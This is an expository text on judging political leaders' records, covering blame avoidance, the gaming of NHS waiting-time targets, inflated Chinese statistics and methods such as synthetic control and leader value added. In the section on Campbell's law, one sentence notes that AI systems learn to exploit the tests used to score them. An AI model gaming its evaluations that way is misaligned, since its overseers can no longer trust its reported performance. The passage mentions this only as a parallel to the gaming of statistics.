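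Weaver listed eight ways politicians avoid blame. A politician can keep the painful choice off the agenda, or redefine the issue to make a less painful option available. She can spend more money to postpone the losses, pass the decision to someone else, or find a scapegoat. She can join whichever side is winning, or get her colleagues to act together so that voters cannot single anyone out. She can also limit her own discretion in advance, so that she can truthfully say she had no choice when the loss arrives.

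Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts the ways officials avoid blame by what they change. Presentational strategies change the story, through excuses, spin and the timing of bad news. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by moving a failing service to a separate body or contracting it out. Policy strategies change what the government does, for example by following a fixed protocol in every case or giving up an activity that could go wrong. Policy strategies make track records hardest to judge. A health minister who closes a risky surgical unit may have protected patients or only her own reputation. Either way, her record shows no deaths there after the closure, and the unit's figures leave out the patients who went untreated.

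Experiments show that some of these methods work, including some kinds of delegation. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which roughly 1,000 people in England heard about badly maintained streets. What they heard about who ran the service varied at random. Participants blamed local politicians less when told that a unit inside the council managed the service than when told that the politicians managed it themselves. Being told that a private firm held the contract did not reduce blame.

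Politicians also gain support by claiming credit. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood, 2012) studied members of the US Congress, who regularly announce grants for their districts. Messages claiming credit won more support than other non-partisan messages, and people responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money. A politician who announces ten small grants can look better than one who quietly secures a large one. The effect is probably smaller for a president, because most voters know little about their member of Congress, while a president's claims get far more scrutiny.

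Voters can assign blame better when they know who had which job. Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked Americans to rank seven officials by their blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Learning the officials' parties led people to blame the other side, but their rankings were more principled when they were told what each official was responsible for. A careful judge can easily look up those responsibilities before listening to any politician's account.

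The judge can also check dates. If President X opens a power station that a predecessor planned and paid for, X deserves little of the credit. If X did start the project, the judge can check whether X said beforehand what it would achieve. Voters often reward leaders for luck, and a claim made only after the good news does little to separate luck from merit. The judge can also apply X's own explanations consistently. If world prices caused last year's slump, as X insists, they probably also helped cause the boom before it.

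### Campbell's law

Checking a claim against a statistic is less useful if the officials' jobs depend on that statistic. In the classic statement of the problem, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the statistic becomes a worse measure and that the work it measures can get worse too. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decision-making, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

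One of Campbell's examples came from work by Seidman and Couzens on the police in Washington, who were under heavy pressure to bring the crime rate down after President Nixon had promised a crackdown. At the time, a theft counted in the national crime index only if the goods were worth $50 or more. After the pressure began, officers valued a smaller share of thefts at or above that sum, which accounted for part of the fall in the crime rate. Campbell also described a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors by test results, where the contractors taught pupils the answers. More recently, AI systems that learn to exploit the tests used to score them have raised a similar problem.

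### Waiting times in the English health service

The best-studied case is the English National Health Service in the 2000s. In 1997 patients waited about 23 weeks on average for hospital treatment, and some waited more than 18 months. From 2001 the Department of Health published annual ratings of each NHS organisation, from zero to three stars, that combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Waiting times were among the few key targets. The Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes how the government cut the maximum wait in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Managers with poor ratings risked public shame and dismissal, while successful ones got more freedom. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

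They expected Soviet forms of cheating to return. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a sensible manager will beat the target only slightly. A hospital that already treats everyone within three months has little reason to keep doing so when the limit is six, and it may let waits grow longer. Managers can also take staff and money from work that nobody measures. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients found that they could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. A voter complained of this to Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign, and he apparently did not know how to respond.

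The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2003 a parliamentary committee heard that the Bristol Eye Hospital had met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that some had "corrected" their response times to fall inside the limit.

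Bevan and Hood concluded that when a hospital reports meeting a target, there are four possibilities. Everything may be going well. The hospital may have met the target by neglecting work that nobody measures. It may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, as with the 48-hour appointments. Or it may have missed the target and altered the data. They wrote in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that neither government nor the public can tell from the reported figures which of these is the case.

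Gaming also distorts comparisons between managers. In 2000 St George's hospital trust in London twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplants, and suspended the programme before the government could withdraw its status as a transplant centre. A less scrupulous trust might have kept quiet and looked better for a while. Bevan and Hood feared that managers who saw honesty punished would learn to cheat. Someone choosing between two managers on the numbers alone could easily promote the worse one.

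Yet waiting times did fall, and the target regime seems to have caused much of the fall. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no such sanctions. They took the change in England's share of patients with long waits between 1997/98 and 2003/04 and subtracted the change in Scotland's, which cancels out anything that affected both countries alike. If the share fell by ten points in England and two in Scotland, for example, the regime would get credit for eight. They found that the number waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the number waiting a year or more by nearly 60%.

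The comparison is imperfect because spending may have risen faster in England and the two countries published their waiting lists differently. Propper and colleagues therefore had to allow for resources, and they used unpublished data as well. The size of the effect varied with the data source, but the direction was the same. They found shorter waits across the whole distribution, not just near the official limit, which is evidence against the fear that good hospitals would let their standards slide.

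They also said that their data could not reveal unintended consequences, so their findings don't account for the Bristol patients. Propper and colleagues describe a more reassuring study by Hauck and Street of three English hospital trusts and one Welsh trust near the border. Mortality rose in the Welsh trust, where the government had dropped its waiting targets, but one trust is weak evidence. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach reduced waits. He is probably right, but how much patients lost elsewhere is still unclear, and a verdict on the health ministers of the time would need to consider that too.

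### Chinese officials and growth

China has applied a similar system to whole provinces, with growth as the main target. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that between 1979 and 1995 provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. But *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no reward for growth among members of the party's Central Committee and put more weight on personal connections. Local officials may still have believed that their careers depended on growth, which would have given them a reason to exaggerate their figures.

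Chinese local governments certainly did exaggerate their output. The government of Inner Mongolia admitted in 2018 that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. For years the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national figure, because the national statistics bureau adjusted the provinces' figures. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked whether the bureau had adjusted them enough. They rebuilt the figures partly from value-added tax receipts, which are expensive to fake because local governments must share the money with Beijing. They estimated that growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figure, which would make the economy roughly 12% smaller in 2016 than reported.

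In his draft, Martinez reached a similar conclusion for an earlier period. By the official figures, China's economy more than tripled between 1992 and 2008, but after his correction it grew to about two and a half times its 1992 size. Several economists disagree, and some think official figures understated Chinese growth in certain years. His correction is also based on the general pattern among autocracies, which may not fit China exactly.

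Even if the larger corrections are right, China grew very fast. Competition between officials may have helped by encouraging them to build roads and court investors, but it may also have led them to borrow too much and tolerate pollution. In both China and England, the targets probably raised real performance and also made the reported figures less reliable. So a government may be wise to set a target even though voters are wise not to take the reported results at face value. How far to trust the results depends on the independent evidence. Unpublished data confirmed that waits fell in England, so the record of waiting times deserves a fair amount of trust, much more than a Chinese provincial governor's claims about output that only his own staff have counted.

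### Independent data, bunching and surprise

The most useful check is a second source that the official does not control, or one where lying costs money. Researchers have checked growth figures against night lights and tax receipts. For inflation, *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices from supermarket websites in Argentina, where the government had taken control of the official index. These prices implied inflation of about 20% a year, against about 8% in the official figures. Hospital waiting times can be checked by surveying patients. Second sources also contain errors, but errors in website prices are unlikely to grow just before an election.

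A judge can also look for bunching, a pile-up of results just on the right side of a threshold. Suppose an ambulance service has an eight-minute limit, and about 70 response times normally fall in each ten-second interval around it. If 120 fall in the last ten seconds before the limit and 20 in the first ten seconds after it, about 50 have probably moved from just over the limit to just under it. In *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, Lyu and colleagues (2018) found that local governments in China just met their growth targets far more often than they just missed them.

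Bunching shows that people responded to the threshold, though it doesn't always show that they cheated. An ambulance crew that sees it has a minute left may simply drive faster. Police can't change the value of stolen goods by working harder, so a pile-up of thefts just below $50 suggests that they altered the records. Local growth figures fall somewhere in between, since officials can bring forward a construction project to reach the target but can't control a whole city's output to a tenth of a point. Checking for bunching also won't catch an official who exaggerates by a wide margin, and President X, who has no published growth target, could inflate the figure every year without causing any bunching.

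The remaining precaution is to judge officials partly on measures they didn't know about in advance. If an inspector picks at random which waiting lists to audit, or which of fifty services to examine this year, neglecting any of them is risky. But officials can't work towards a goal that nobody has told them about, and a manager sacked over a hidden criterion has a fair complaint. So unannounced measures are better suited to judging a record from outside than to running a department. A voter could look at infant mortality in X's country, as measured by foreign researchers' household surveys, provided X has never campaigned on it. This figure may be noisier than GDP and further from what she cares about, and it will lose its value as a check once X learns that voters are watching it.

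## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Even with an accurate growth figure, a voter still has to estimate how the country would have done without President X (the counterfactual). The usual approach is to find similar people or places that did not have the ruler or the policy. The reliability of the comparison depends mainly on why they did not. It is most reliable when the reason was chance alone, and least reliable when a researcher had to construct a comparison group afterward.

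### Reforms as experiments

In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) urged governments to test reforms as scientists test treatments. He complained that politicians promote each reform as though it were certain to succeed, so an honest evaluation can only embarrass them. He thought a politician should instead commit to solving the problem, announcing that she would try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if A brought no real improvement. That way she could admit that A had failed and still keep her job.

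The best test of policy A is a randomized trial, in which the government chooses at random who gets the policy and who doesn't. If the groups are large, random selection makes them alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured. Any later difference too big to be due to chance must come from the policy.

Officials tend to think it unfair to refuse people help by lottery, but Campbell replied that when help is scarce some people will go without it anyway, and a lottery is fairer than favouring those who are best at getting attention. Most children could not have had Salk's polio vaccine in the year of its trials because there was too little of it, so giving some of them an injection of salt water deprived nobody. A government that intends to reach everyone can still choose by lottery which districts go first, and compare them with the last districts before the policy reaches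 those.

*The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* describes how support for randomized trials of social programmes grew in the United States between 1970 and the early 2000s, largely through studies of welfare reform. The trials turned out not to need strong financial incentives, tight control over operations or a small scale, all of which were thought necessary at first.

### A lottery for health insurance

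In 2008 the state of Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in a part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Nearly 90,000 people signed up, and the state drew about 35,000 of them by lottery. Winners could then apply, but many never sent in the forms and others earned too much to qualify, so about 30% of the winners enrolled.

*The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) compared lottery winners with losers after a year. The winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance, saw doctors more, had less medical debt and described their own health as better. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) then reported physical measurements of 6,387 winners and 5,842 losers, taken about two years after the draw.

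Most of the winners never got Medicaid, so comparing winners with losers understates the effect of insurance. Winning raised the share of people with Medicaid by 24.1 points and lowered the share showing signs of depression by about 2.2 points. Dividing 2.2 by 0.241 gives a fall of about 9 points among people who got Medicaid because they won, which is large given that about 30% of the losers showed such signs. The division is valid only if winning affected people's health solely through insurance, which seems reasonable here.

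Medicaid also nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills, but it had no detectable effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Opponents of expanding Medicaid emphasized this result. Supporters answered that too few participants had high blood pressure at the start for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Their objection was reasonable, because the margin of error ran from a fall of about 3 units of systolic pressure to a rise of about 2. The trial had a clearer result for emergency care. Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014) found that Medicaid increased emergency department visits by about 40%, although many politicians had hoped that insured people would go to a family doctor instead.

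A trial can still mislead if many participants drop out, or if the policy works differently on a larger scale. Insuring 10,000 people in Oregon put little strain on its doctors, but insuring everyone at once might have produced queues. The trial also provides a lot of evidence about Medicaid but almost none about Oregon's governor at the time. Nobody will randomly assign presidents to countries, so the strongest method can test a ruler's policies but not the ruler. Campbell wanted a moratorium on research that rates individual administrators, because he expected officials who felt threatened to sabotage the measurements.

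### Cutoffs and accidents

When a rule or an accident does roughly what a lottery would have done, researchers call it a natural experiment. A leader's sudden death in office is one, since the date of a heart attack has little to do with the state of the economy. Campbell was more interested in cutoffs, and recommended a method called regression discontinuity for programmes that have to choose the neediest or most deserving people.

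Suppose a job-training scheme accepts everyone whose family income is below $20,000. The trainees come from poorer families than the people it rejects, so two years later they may well earn less on average even if the training is good. But a family on $19,900 is hardly different from one on $20,100. If later earnings rise smoothly with family income except for a sudden drop of $1,000 at the cutoff, the training probably raised earnings by about $1,000.

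This works only if the scheme applies the cutoff strictly. Campbell used simulated data to show that when officials make exceptions, a worthless programme can appear to work, because the people they let in are often better in ways that the score doesn't capture. Applicants who know the limit may also understate their income, which would show up as bunching just below $20,000. Even a valid result applies only to people near the cutoff. Campbell suggested studying men who had narrowly passed or failed the army's ability test, but warned that researchers could learn little from the results about how military service benefits the most able recruits.

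The vote share needed to win an election is also a cutoff. Comparing towns where a party's candidate barely won with towns where the candidate barely lost can show what difference the party makes. But this method needs a great many elections to show anything, so it can't be used to judge one president.

### Comparing changes across places

National governments usually apply a reform everywhere at once, so the simplest comparison is with the year before. Campbell's example of how badly this comparison can mislead is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. After a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff had the state enforce its speed limits more strictly than ever before. There were 284 deaths in 1956, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives.

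But deaths went up and down every year, and a governor is most likely to act in a record year. If you roll a die until you get a six, the next roll will be lower five times out of six, whatever you do in between. Campbell called this kind of illusion a regression artifact and thought it the most common form of self-deception in writing about reform. He sarcastically advised officials who needed a success no matter what to pick the worst year and the worst place, since things there were likely to improve anyway.

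He then compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell there too between 1955 and 1956, perhaps because of the weather or safer cars, so the crackdown didn't save all 40 of the lives Ribicoff claimed. But Connecticut's death rate had been rising relative to the other states' before 1956, and afterwards it fell faster than theirs for several years. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect. It also had drawbacks that Ribicoff didn't mention. Arrests for driving with a suspended licence rose markedly, and judges may have become more reluctant to convict.

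Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Propper and colleagues used it to compare English and Scottish waiting times. It works only if the two places would have changed by the same amount without the reform. Campbell gave the example of pupils who study Latin. Their English vocabulary may grow faster than other pupils', but it might have done so without Latin. The method also fails if a new leader changes how officials keep records. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply because officers had begun to record complaints they used to ignore, while the number of murders hardly changed.

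A voter's first guess that President X added 2 points a year comes from the same calculation.

| | The country | The region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under other rulers | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Under X | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 points |
| Change | 2.0 points | 0 | 2.0 points |

Because the region grew at the same rate throughout, the 2-point estimate equals the increase in the country's own growth rate. If the region's growth had risen to 3% during X's term, the estimate would have been only 1 point.

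All this assumes that the country would have kept its 1-point lead and no more, which is doubtful if X inherited a slump that was about to end. X's boom may also have drawn investment away from the neighbours. In that case their 2% is partly X's doing, and the comparison overstates X's contribution.

A voter can get some idea of how unusual 2 points is by repeating the calculation for every other country in the region, which researchers call a placebo test. If five of twenty neighbours improved by as much over the same eight years, under rulers nobody thinks remarkable, X's 2 points may well be luck.

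### Building a synthetic country

A regional average may include countries that have little in common with X's country. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted mix of countries, chosen to resemble X's before the event. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 in a study of the Basque Country, where violent conflict had begun around 1970. Mendez's *Synthetic Control in R* reproduces that case, drawing the mix from Spain's sixteen other regions.

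The researcher begins by choosing an outcome, usually GDP per person, and the year of the event. Next comes a donor pool, a list of places that resemble the country but did not go through the event. A computer then searches for the weights that bring the mix as close as possible to the country in the years before. No weight may be negative and they must add up to one. In symbols, it finds the weights *W* that make

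*(Y − XW)′ V (Y − XW)*

as small as possible, where *Y* holds the country's own figures from before the event, *X* holds the donors' figures, and *V* sets how much each figure counts. For the years after the event, the researcher applies the same weights to the donors' actual results and subtracts:

*effect in year t = the country's GDP in year t − the sum of (each donor's weight × its GDP in year t)*

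Suppose X's country has two donors, A and B. Before X took office, A grew by 4% a year and B by 1%, so a mix of two parts A and one part B grew by 3%, the same as X's country. If A and B carry on as before, the mix also grows by 3% during X's term, and X gets credit for the other 2 points of the country's 5% growth. But if A exports copper, as X's country does, and a rise in the price of copper lifts A's growth to 5.5%, the mix grows by 4% and X's credit falls to 1 point. The regional average would not have shown this if other countries in the region had slowed down at the same time.

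Finally, the researcher runs a placebo test. They pretend that the event happened in each donor country in turn and work out how often this produces a gap as large as the real one, after allowing for how well each mix fitted before the event. If 2 of 24 donors show a larger gap, the p-value is 2/24, or about 8%.

Synthetic control fails if the fit before the event is poor, or if something else hits the country or its main donors afterwards. The result can also depend on choices that look minor. A well-known 2015 study by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method to estimate the economic cost of reunification to West Germany. *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* (2018) showed that some of that study's secondary checks gave different results with other software or when the variables were in a different order, though the main result hardly changed.

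Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, raised more serious objections. He pointed out that the donor pool left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could have made West Germany's losses look bigger. The GDP figures were also in current prices, although the article described them as inflation-adjusted. When Francis used inflation-adjusted figures, with each year from 1960 to 2003 in turn as the base year, only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10. In *Erratum*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) acknowledged that they had mislabelled the figures but maintained that this did not affect the validity of the analysis. Mislabelling alone might not, but if most versions of the same data don't support the conclusion, the case for it is weaker than it looked.

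### Hugo Chávez's Venezuela

Hugo Chávez governed Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013, and for much of that time the economy grew strongly. The Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, quotes the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz calling the country's growth "very impressive" in 2007. But Venezuela depends on oil, and oil prices had risen steeply. *The Wealth Chavez Wasted* (Appel 2014) reproduces Dorothy Kronick's comparison with the rest of Latin America. She argued that Chávez had by far the largest resource windfall in the region, yet Venezuela had slower growth and higher inflation than neighbours with smaller windfalls, and did no better than many of them at reducing poverty or infant mortality.

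In *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez*, Grier and Maynard used synthetic control to compare Venezuela with a mix of similar countries that represented business as usual. They found that income per person fell dramatically relative to the mix. Poverty, health and inequality all improved under Chávez, but they improved in the comparison cases too, so Grier and Maynard did not credit him with those improvements.

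Kevin Grier later extended the work from Venezuela to three other countries with left-wing populist governments: Nicaragua, Bolivia and Ecuador. *The Economic & Social Consequences of Left-Populist Regimes in Latin America* (Absher, Grier and Grier 2018) uses different data and a donor pool of 24 countries, including more oil exporters. For Venezuela, they found an even larger loss of income than Grier and Maynard had, though the estimate was less precise. On average, the four countries ended up about $2,000 per person poorer than their synthetic versions, with no significant effect on infant mortality or inequality. They describe the income loss as about 25%, which is $2,000 divided by the countries' final average income of $8,000. As a share of the $10,000 the countries would apparently have had otherwise, the loss is 20%.

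To test whether chance could explain the average loss, Absher and colleagues compared it with every possible combination of four placebos, one from each country's analysis. With 24 donors and four countries, there were 24⁴, or 331,776, combinations. The loss was significant at the 5% level in every year but the fourth.

The placebo tests can't show what caused the loss, because a ruler's term includes whatever else happened during it. The synthetic Nicaragua is 61% Honduras, 21% Mexico, 13% United States and 5% Chile, and it tracked the real country closely before the Sandinistas took power in 1979. But the real Nicaragua then fought rebels backed by the United States for most of the 1980s, and the estimate counts the war damage as an effect of Sandinista rule. In Venezuela, Chávez's opponents organised a strike that crippled the oil industry for two months from December 2002. His critics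 can answer that he provoked it and that the oil boom should have more than made up for it. He probably managed the economy badly, but nobody knows exactly how much of the loss he caused.

A long stay in office is also poor evidence of success. In *Lessons from Populism in Latin America*, Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner (2026) found that the region's populist leaders of the past fifty-five years weakened institutions and the economy, and that how long they lasted depended on conditions abroad, especially the terms of trade (the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports). Chávez, for example, was lucky to govern while oil was expensive.

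Economists have also used synthetic control to question a right-wing ruler's reputation. Admirers of Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a coup in 1973, credit him with the country's later prosperity. The economist Escalante found that Chilean income per person fell far short of a synthetic Chile's for at least the first fifteen years after the coup. But Chile was already in a severe economic crisis in 1973, so it is hard to build a mix of other countries that shows how Chile would have recovered under someone else.

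### Populist leaders as a class

Luck can't be averaged out with only one ruler. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) therefore applied synthetic control to populists as a group. They defined a populist as a leader who divides society into "the people" and "the elites" and claims to be the sole representative of the people. The definition excluded economic policy because counting only reckless spenders as populists would have guaranteed the result. They searched 770 academic works on populism for each of 1,482 leaders of 60 countries since 1900, and classed 51 of the leaders as populists, including Juan Perón, Silvio Berlusconi and Indira Gandhi.

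For each populist with enough data, they built a synthetic country, a mix of other countries whose combined GDP had followed the same path over the fifteen years before the leader took office. They then tracked both for fifteen years afterwards. On average, GDP per person ended up about 10% lower under the populists than in the synthetic countries. That is roughly 0.7 points of growth a year, so the 2 points credited to President X would be a very large effect by comparison. The gap took two or three years to open, so a voter judging a populist at the end of a first term might have seen little wrong.

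Populists tend to win power after a crisis, so their countries may have been heading for trouble anyway. Funke and colleagues estimate that a banking crisis raises the chance of a populist taking power by more than 40 percentage points. Their matching deals with this problem fairly well. Although they matched only on GDP, about 38% of both the populists' countries and the synthetic countries had suffered a banking crisis in the five years before the populist took power, against 20% of the whole donor pool.

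They also ran two kinds of placebo test. In more than 1,500 runs, they pretended that the populist had come to power in some other country, and the real gap was three to four times as large as the average placebo gap. They then pretended that each populist had taken office five years early. Average GDP followed the synthetic path until the real date and then fell behind.

These results are good evidence about populists in general, but we can't conclude much from them about any one leader. Most individual leaders' effects fell in the worst third of the placebo results, where a third of ordinary leaders' effects would fall by chance. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that Evo Morales of Bolivia presided over lasting growth, even though Bolivia is one of the four countries in Absher and colleagues' poor average result.

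The fifteen-year window also extends well past most of the leaders' time in office. Populists stay in power for five and a half years on average, so many of the later losses occurred under successors. It is fair to blame the populist for some of these losses, because public debt ends up as much as 10 points of GDP higher than in the synthetic countries, but successors can also make things worse themselves.

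Other researchers' lists of populists differ from that of Funke and colleagues. Two databases that use a similar definition match theirs on 86% and 91% of shared cases, while two Latin American lists based partly on economic policy match it on only 68% and 61%. The results hold up with these other lists.

Changing the period matters more. Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, repeated the paper's simpler regressions but added the years from 1915 to 1945, which the original left out. The yearly loss of growth shrank from 0.97 to 0.43 percentage points over the first five years, and from 0.73 to 0.53 over fifteen years. Neither new estimate is statistically significant. Wartime figures are noisy, so leaving them out is defensible, and the replication didn't test the synthetic controls. Still, the results suggest that 10% is nearer the top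 of the plausible range than the middle.

### Wars that did not happen

Each of these methods measures one outcome at a time. Funke and colleagues had to build new synthetic countries for inequality, tariffs, debt, inflation and the independence of the courts. They found that inequality barely changed under populists, while the courts, elections and press became less free. A ruler makes hundreds of decisions in a term, and most affect outcomes that nobody has measured in enough countries to build a comparison.

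The cost of a disaster that a ruler prevented is even harder to estimate. *The Economic Costs of Civil War* (Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda, 2014) used synthetic control on 20 countries and found that civil war cost them an average of 17.5% of GDP per person a year. No one can do the same for a war that a ruler avoided, because it has no start date and no drop in GDP to explain.

Suppose a president inherits a 10% risk of civil war and removes it with a peace deal that costs 1% of GDP a year in concessions to the rebels. If a war would be as costly as Costalli and colleagues' average, the deal avoids an expected loss of 1.75% of GDP a year, so it is worth making even without counting the lives saved. But the countries in the donor pool will mostly be at peace, since researchers usually leave out those that suffered large shocks. Compared with them, the president's country will look 1% poorer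 with no visible benefit, so an economist who applies the method correctly will conclude that the deal was a mistake.

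## Separating a ruler's skill from luck

Based on the comparison with the region and with other rulers, President X's estimated contribution to growth was about 2 percentage points a year. If rulers had no influence on growth, all of that would be luck, so a judge should first find out whether rulers affect growth.

### Deaths in office

Comparing growth under one ruler with growth under the next doesn't separate skill from luck, because the economy affects who rules. Voters throw out governments in recessions, and coups are rarer in booms. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by using deaths in office as a natural experiment. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 who were assassinated, because a bad economy can provoke an assassination. They dropped another 20 because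 of gaps in the data or because the deaths came too close together, which left 57.

For each of the 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after it. Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed by more than usual when a ruler died. They calculated

*J = the average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/5)*

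Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth, which measures how far a typical year is from the average. The term 2σ²/5 is how large the squared change would be on average from chance alone, so J should be about 1 if rulers don't matter. It was 1.31. If the quality of one ruler tells us nothing about the quality of the next, the excess gives the spread of leader effects, where a leader effect is the yearly growth that one ruler adds or removes:

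*spread of leader effects = σ × √((J − 1)/5)*

With *σ* at about 6 points, a ruler who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 6 × √(0.31/5) = 1.5 points of growth a year, which makes the economy about 13% larger after eight years. Growth fell by only 0.1 points on average after a ruler's death, as one would expect if some of the dead rulers had been good and others bad.

The finding passed several checks. Growth in earlier years didn't predict the deaths, and when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared. The main weaknesses are that the sample has only 57 deaths and that rulers who die in office are about eight years older than the typical ruler.

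The effect came from autocracies. Among autocrats, J was 1.62 and the spread of leader effects was 2.1 points a year. The effects were strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain the ruler. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, but democratic leaders may still differ, because a small sample can miss a small effect.

In some countries, growth changed sharply after a ruler died. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. After many other rulers' deaths, growth hardly changed.

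European history shows a similar pattern. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The power of leaders, the strength of institutions* describes a study by Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer of 339 reigns in 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries. To measure a monarch's ability independently of how well the country was doing, they used inbreeding, which makes cognitive and physical problems more likely. Charles II of Spain was about as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. A monarch one standard deviation more able enlarged the state's territory by 14% and its urban population by 16%. Where a parliament or constitution limited the monarch, ability made no measurable difference. Inbreeding is a less reliable test than sudden death, because a dynasty in political trouble may have had its own reasons to marry cousins, but the agreement between two such different methods is reassuring.

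### Which rulers matter

It is much harder to tell which rulers are good. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate the effect of every national ruler since 1950 on economic growth. They adapted a method that economists use to rate schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, treating each ruler as a teacher and each year's growth as a noisy test score.

They first subtracted the region's average growth in each year, which removes anything that affected the whole region, such as a commodity boom. They assumed that what remains has three parts:

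*a country's lead over its region in one year = leader effect + country effect + noise*

The country effect covers lasting features such as geography and institutions. The noise covers luck and errors in the data, and is different every year. Their estimate of the leader effect is

*estimate = ψ × (G − γ × H)*

where *G* is the country's average lead over the region under this ruler and *H* is its average lead under its other rulers. The two weights, *γ* and *ψ*, are both between 0 and 1.

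The weight *γ* is the share of *H* that belongs to the country:

*γ = C² / (C² + E²/M + L²/K)*

*C* is the spread of country effects, *E* the spread of yearly noise and *L* the spread of leader effects. *M* is the number of years under other rulers and *K* the number of those rulers. If the country has had many other rulers over many years, their luck and personal qualities mostly cancel out, so *H* is a good measure of the country and *γ* is high. If it has had only one other ruler, for six years, *H* may reflect that person or a few lucky harvests.

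The weight *ψ* is the share of the remaining lead that belongs to the ruler:

*ψ = L² / (L² + C² × (1 − γ) + E²/T)*

Here *T* is the ruler's years in office. The top of the fraction is signal, the part of the result due to the ruler, and the bottom is signal plus noise. Multiplying by *ψ* is called shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards zero, the average ruler's leader effect. The pull is stronger when the evidence is noisier. With a leader spread of 1.5, a country spread of 1, yearly noise of 5 and six or seven other rulers over 42 years, *ψ* is about 0.15 after two years in office and 0.57 after twenty.

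Easterly and Pennings tested the method with a simulation. They kept the real list of countries and terms of office but drew the growth rates at random, using the same spreads of 1.5, 1 and 5. Because they knew each simulated leader's true effect, they could measure how far off each method's estimates were. The table shows the typical error.

| How the judge rates rulers | Typical error, in points of growth a year |
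|---|---|
| Average growth in office, relative to the region | 3.22 |
| Assume that every ruler is equally good | 1.50 |
| Shrinkage with the two weights | 1.28 |

In the simulation, taking a ruler's growth in office at face value gave a less accurate estimate of the leader's effect than ignoring growth. When a ruler's average growth was 1 point higher, the true leader effect was only 0.18 points higher. Shrinking the estimates toward the mean reduced the error by only about 15% compared with ignoring growth, even though the simulation used exactly the model that the method assumes.

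Easterly and Pennings then applied the method to real rulers who had served at least three years. They could distinguish the leader effect from zero for only 44 of 646, or about 7%, of whom 26 were good for growth and 18 were bad. If yearly noise were 1 point rather than 5, the method could identify about 40% of rulers, so the difficulty comes mostly from noise. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025) used a more robust way of calculating the margins of error and again found that relatively few rulers had an effect distinguishable from zero.

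Some of the 44 are famous, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Idi Amin of Uganda. The highest estimate, 3.25 points a year, belongs to Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, isn't one of the 44. China's growth was very noisy and was also high under most of its other rulers. Only 15 of the 44 are among the 25 best or 25 worst rulers by average growth in office.

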